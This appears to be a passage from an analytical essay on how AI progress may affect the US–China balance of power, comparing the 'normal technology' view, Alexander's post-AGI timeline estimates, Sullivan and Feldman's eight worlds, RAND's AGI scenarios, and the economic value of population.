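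Narayanan and Kapoor separate three processes that run at different speeds. Researchers invent new methods, companies turn them into products, and people and organisations adopt the products. They think adoption lags decades behind technical ability in fields where mistakes are dangerous, because institutions and rules change slowly. A high exam score is therefore weak evidence of economic effects. A model that passes a law exam still has to fit into the work of a law firm, which has clients, deadlines and liability for mistakes.

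This view is compatible with an intermediate outcome, in which AI gradually takes over much of today's work, as earlier machines did, and people move to other work. It is also compatible with AI remaining an ordinary tool, so evidence for the view does not show which of the two outcomes is more likely.

Economic evidence from the first half of 2026 mostly fits the view. In *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate*, the journalist Derek Thompson (2026) accepts its account of the labour market. According to Kapoor and Narayanan's summary of his reasons, American growth was average, unemployment was below 5 percent, and employment and wages were rising even in jobs that had seemed vulnerable. But a good year for employment is weak evidence, because believers in superintelligence also expect its largest effects to come later. The blogger oliviahelens, in *AI is Not Normal Technology*,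 argues that gradual early effects do not show that AI will keep behaving like earlier technologies. She still thinks Narayanan and Kapoor are probably closer to right than wrong about the labour market in 2035.

Progress in 2026 counted more heavily against the view that AI is an ordinary technology in cases where attackers use it. Thompson thinks the danger of cyberattacks and biological weapons makes AI abnormal. Kapoor and Narayanan reply that governments cannot stop dangerous AI from spreading, so they should invest in resilience, meaning many separate defences throughout society. They write that rival states can match the most capable models within months. But they concede that attackers can skip the slow process by which organisations adopt AI. A military hacking unit can skip it too, so the delays that support their economic argument do not protect a state from a rival's short lead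 in cyber.

Kapoor and Narayanan also examined Google's claim in May that a team of AI agents had built an operating system from a single prompt for $916. The prompt was thousands of lines long, and Google did not release the code or check whether the agents had copied existing programs. Even so, Kapoor and Narayanan accept that there is mounting evidence that agents can work on certain tasks for very long periods without getting stuck.

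The largest uncertainty is whether AI research will start to drive itself. In *What will be left for us to work on?*, a July talk, Narayanan (2026) says his framework is correct unless and until something like recursive self-improvement breaks the pattern, a possibility that does not worry him much. The rejected results in the study by Kirgis and colleagues support his view. METR's finding that AI had roughly doubled the pace of progress at Anthropic points the other way, although it does not show that the acceleration will sustain itself. The evidence from 2026 does not refute the prediction of slow economic change, but it makes the main exception, recursive self-improvement, more plausible.

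### Alexander's estimates of how long it could last

Alexander defines AGI as AI able to do 90 percent of knowledge-work jobs. He gives a 25 percent chance that it arrives by 2027, 50 percent by 2034 and 75 percent by 2045. He also estimates how long several further changes would take after AGI arrives.

| Change after AGI | 25% chance it takes less than | 50% chance it takes less than | 75% chance it takes less than |
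|---|---|---|---|
| AI surpasses the top human geniuses in 90% of fields | 1 year | 4 years | 10 years |
| AI could produce a century of new technology in one year | 2 years | 10 years | 50 years |
| AI actually does half of all knowledge-work jobs | 3 years | 10 years | No estimate |

The second change is what Alexander calls "Bostromian superintelligence", after Nick Bostrom. It assumes that the AI controls its own laboratories and factories, so it is a much higher standard than outperforming geniuses. His estimates imply a one-in-four chance that it will take more than 50 years.

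Each of Alexander's figures for Bostromian superintelligence is five times the one before, so they fit a bell curve on a logarithmic scale. On that curve, the chance that the gap lasts more than 20 years is about 39 percent. The same method, applied to the upper half of his estimates for surpassing geniuses, gives about 12 percent. Superintelligence in the ordinary sense probably falls between these two standards, so on his numbers the chance of an intermediate period of 20 years or more after AGI is between 12 and 39 percent.

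The curve also gives about a 10 percent chance that Bostromian superintelligence arrives within six months of AGI. In that case, a country with a six-month lead would have superintelligence before its rival had AGI.

Alexander's figures are one careful writer's guesses, so they are weak evidence. Narayanan and Kapoor have criticised estimates of existential risk from AI as speculation that looks more reliable because it has numbers attached, and the same criticism applies here. Alexander says that nobody knows how fast recursive self-improvement will go. His figures are still useful because he expects rapid progress but allows for an intermediate period of decades. He also expects AI to surpass human geniuses, in most cases, before ordinary businesses have finished adopting human-level AI. If so, an economy in which human-level AI does half the work may never exist for long.

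### What a lead is worth in eight possible worlds

Sullivan and Feldman ask whether AI will reach superintelligence, whether rivals can easily catch up, and whether China is racing to the frontier. Each question has two possible answers, which makes eight possible worlds, and the value of an American lead is different in each.

| World | AI | Catching up | China | What an American lead is worth |
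|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Superintelligence | Hard | Racing | Possibly lasting dominance, if the United States gets there first |
| 2 | Superintelligence | Hard | Not racing | A period alone at the top, until China starts racing |
| 3 | Superintelligence | Easy | Racing | A short advantage while the follower is vulnerable |
| 4 | Superintelligence | Easy | Not racing | A brief chance to strengthen defences or block others |
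| 5 | Bounded and jagged | Hard | Racing | A useful edge that takes constant investment to keep |
| 6 | Bounded and jagged | Hard | Not racing | A comfortable lead and time to build on it |
| 7 | Bounded and jagged | Easy | Racing | Little, unless American products also spread faster |
| 8 | Bounded and jagged | Easy | Not racing | Little, as in the contest over 5G phone networks |

China's position in 2026 is clearest on the second question. Catching up has been fairly easy so far, with Chinese companies usually matching American models within about half a year. Beijing also seems to put more effort into adoption than into reaching the frontier first, although Chinese laboratories are clearly competing. If this continues and AI stops short of superintelligence, the world will resemble World 7 or 8, and a six-month lead would matter little. If AI doesn't stop short, the world will resemble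 World 3 or 4, and the same lead could leave the follower dangerously exposed.

The answers to the three questions affect one another. Rapid self-improvement would make catching up harder, while easy copying would discourage investment and make progress more likely to slow. Superintelligence is therefore more likely to come with hard catch-up, and bounded AI with easy catch-up. This makes the extremes more likely than they would be if all eight worlds were equally likely.

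A lead also matters less in a bounded world because progress is slow. If AI's capability doubled only every five years, a six-month lead would make the leader's models only 7 percent more capable than the follower's. The leader would gain more from adopting AI well than from extending its lead by a few months.

Policies that make sense in one world can backfire in another. In World 1, Sullivan and Feldman think Washington should tighten export controls as far as it can enforce them and consider a programme like the Manhattan Project. In World 7, they think secrecy would achieve little and the United States might do better to release safe models openly, so that other countries use them instead of Chinese ones. How well chip controls work also depends on why catching up is easy. They can delay China if it relies on distillation or theft, but are nearly useless if it has good chips of its own.

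Sullivan and Feldman advise governments to plan for the world they think most likely, while protecting themselves against the worst ones and preferring policies they can reverse. In *Import AI 473*, Clark describes a RAND paper that similarly urges the United States to spend money now to keep its options open. This advice is sensible, but some choices, such as export controls that push China into making its own chips, are hard to reverse.

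The framework is less useful for distinguishing an intermediate outcome from an ordinary tool, because both count as bounded and jagged. The difference affects how much a country loses by adopting AI slowly. It loses little if AI saves office workers an hour a week, but a large part of its potential output if AI could do half of their work.

### RAND's eight futures after AGI

In the RAND report *How Artificial General Intelligence Could Affect the Rise and Fall of Nations*, Pavel, Ke and colleagues (2025) instead assume that AGI, meaning AI that can perform any intellectual task a human can, is possible and will be transformative. They interviewed 26 people and developed eight scenarios, which they chose for their impact rather than their likelihood.

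| Result | Several actors develop AGI | One actor leads |
|---|---|---|
| The United States gains power | Multilateral Coalition of Democracies Leads | The New '90s |
| Its adversaries gain power | Cold War 2 | Authoritarian Advantage |
| Both lose power | The Wild Frontier | The AGI Coup |
| AGI development halts | The Corked Bottle | Mushroom Cloud Computing |

None of the eight scenarios has AI progress levelling off for technical reasons. But several could still involve AI that is more than an ordinary tool and less than superintelligence, because having AGI does not mean having superintelligence. In Cold War 2, for example, the United States and China both develop AGI and use it throughout their economies and armed forces. AI narrows the gap between them, and the United States loses its clear economic and military edge. The leading power could therefore be worse off with AGI than without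 it, even if its models never fell behind.

The RAND researchers associate American dominance with the kind of lead in their New '90s scenario, where other countries create AGI more than a year after the United States and put it to use years later. That lead in models is at least twice what the United States had in 2026, and the scenario also requires a lead in adoption, which the country does not clearly have. In discussing another scenario, Pavel and colleagues admit that a fast follower might get most of the benefits of AI anyway.

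In the Authoritarian Advantage scenario, China gains power by using AGI throughout its economy and society. It sells surveillance systems and infrastructure abroad, and its industrial robots replace low-skilled workers. Meanwhile, unemployment and disinformation weaken the United States. Population matters most directly in this scenario, since robots would let China keep its factories running with fewer workers.

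In the Corked Bottle scenario, a serious accident leads to a treaty that restricts AGI. The United States and China both sign it but secretly work around it, because neither can verify that the other is complying. The treaty slows AI down, but it also makes each country's progress harder for the other to see. An intermediate outcome caused by restraint could therefore be less stable than one caused by technical limits, because either side could end it by cheating.

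### Whether population matters most in the intermediate case

A large population may be most valuable if AI stops between an ordinary tool and superintelligence. Superintelligence with enough robots could produce almost everything without people. If AI stops short of that, countries still need people for whatever it cannot do, and a country with more people could use more AI.

The production formula used for ageing countries gives a way to test this. If machines and buildings stay the same, a small increase in the number of workers raises output by about

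(1 − a) × s × increase in workers.

Here a is capital's share of income, and s is the percentage rise in total labour, human and machine, when the number of people rises by 1 percent. The table shows the effect of 10 percent more workers when a is 0.4.

| Outcome | s | Increase in output |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary tool, with people doing all the work | 1 | 6% |
| Intermediate, with machines doing four fifths of the work and easily replacing people | 0.2 | 1% |
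| Intermediate, with plentiful machines but essential work that only people can do | 0.9 | 5% |
| Superintelligence with robots for every job | Near 0 | Near 0 |

As long as doubling both people and machines doubles total labour, s cannot be more than 1. By this measure, population matters most when AI is an ordinary tool. It could matter almost as much in an intermediate outcome, but only if machines are poor substitutes for the people who remain and those people have the right skills. If the scarce work is judgement or skilled repair, a country gains little from more people who can do neither.

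A better version of the claim is that, in an intermediate outcome, many countries could use nearly the same AI, which might reduce the differences between them in output per person. Population would then explain more of the difference in their total output, even if an extra worker added less than before.

China could benefit from shared AI without catching up completely. Its output per head at purchasing power parity is about a third of the American level. If shared AI raised that to half, the two countries would be equal on Beckley's measure of net resources, because China has about four times as many people.

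China's population advantage would shrink with time. The UN projects that China will have only about 1.5 times as many people as the United States in 2100, and China would then need 81 percent of American output per head to equal the United States. Population would therefore help China most if AI levelled off soon and spread quickly.

Access to the same AI may also not bring countries' incomes closer together. In Benzell and colleagues' model it doesn't, because low wages delay automation in poorer countries. Countries also need electricity, machines and competent managers to turn AI into output, and these differ between countries much more than access to AI does.

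Population changes also take time to matter. China's population aged 25 to 54 is due to fall by about 10 percent in a decade, which would lower output by about 6 percent if people still did all the work and nothing else changed. Ten years is also Alexander's median estimate for the time from AGI to Bostromian superintelligence. If the intermediate period began in 2035 and lasted 50 years, this age group would shrink by more than half, and whether machines could replace those workers would matter far more than a gap of a few months between American and Chinese models.
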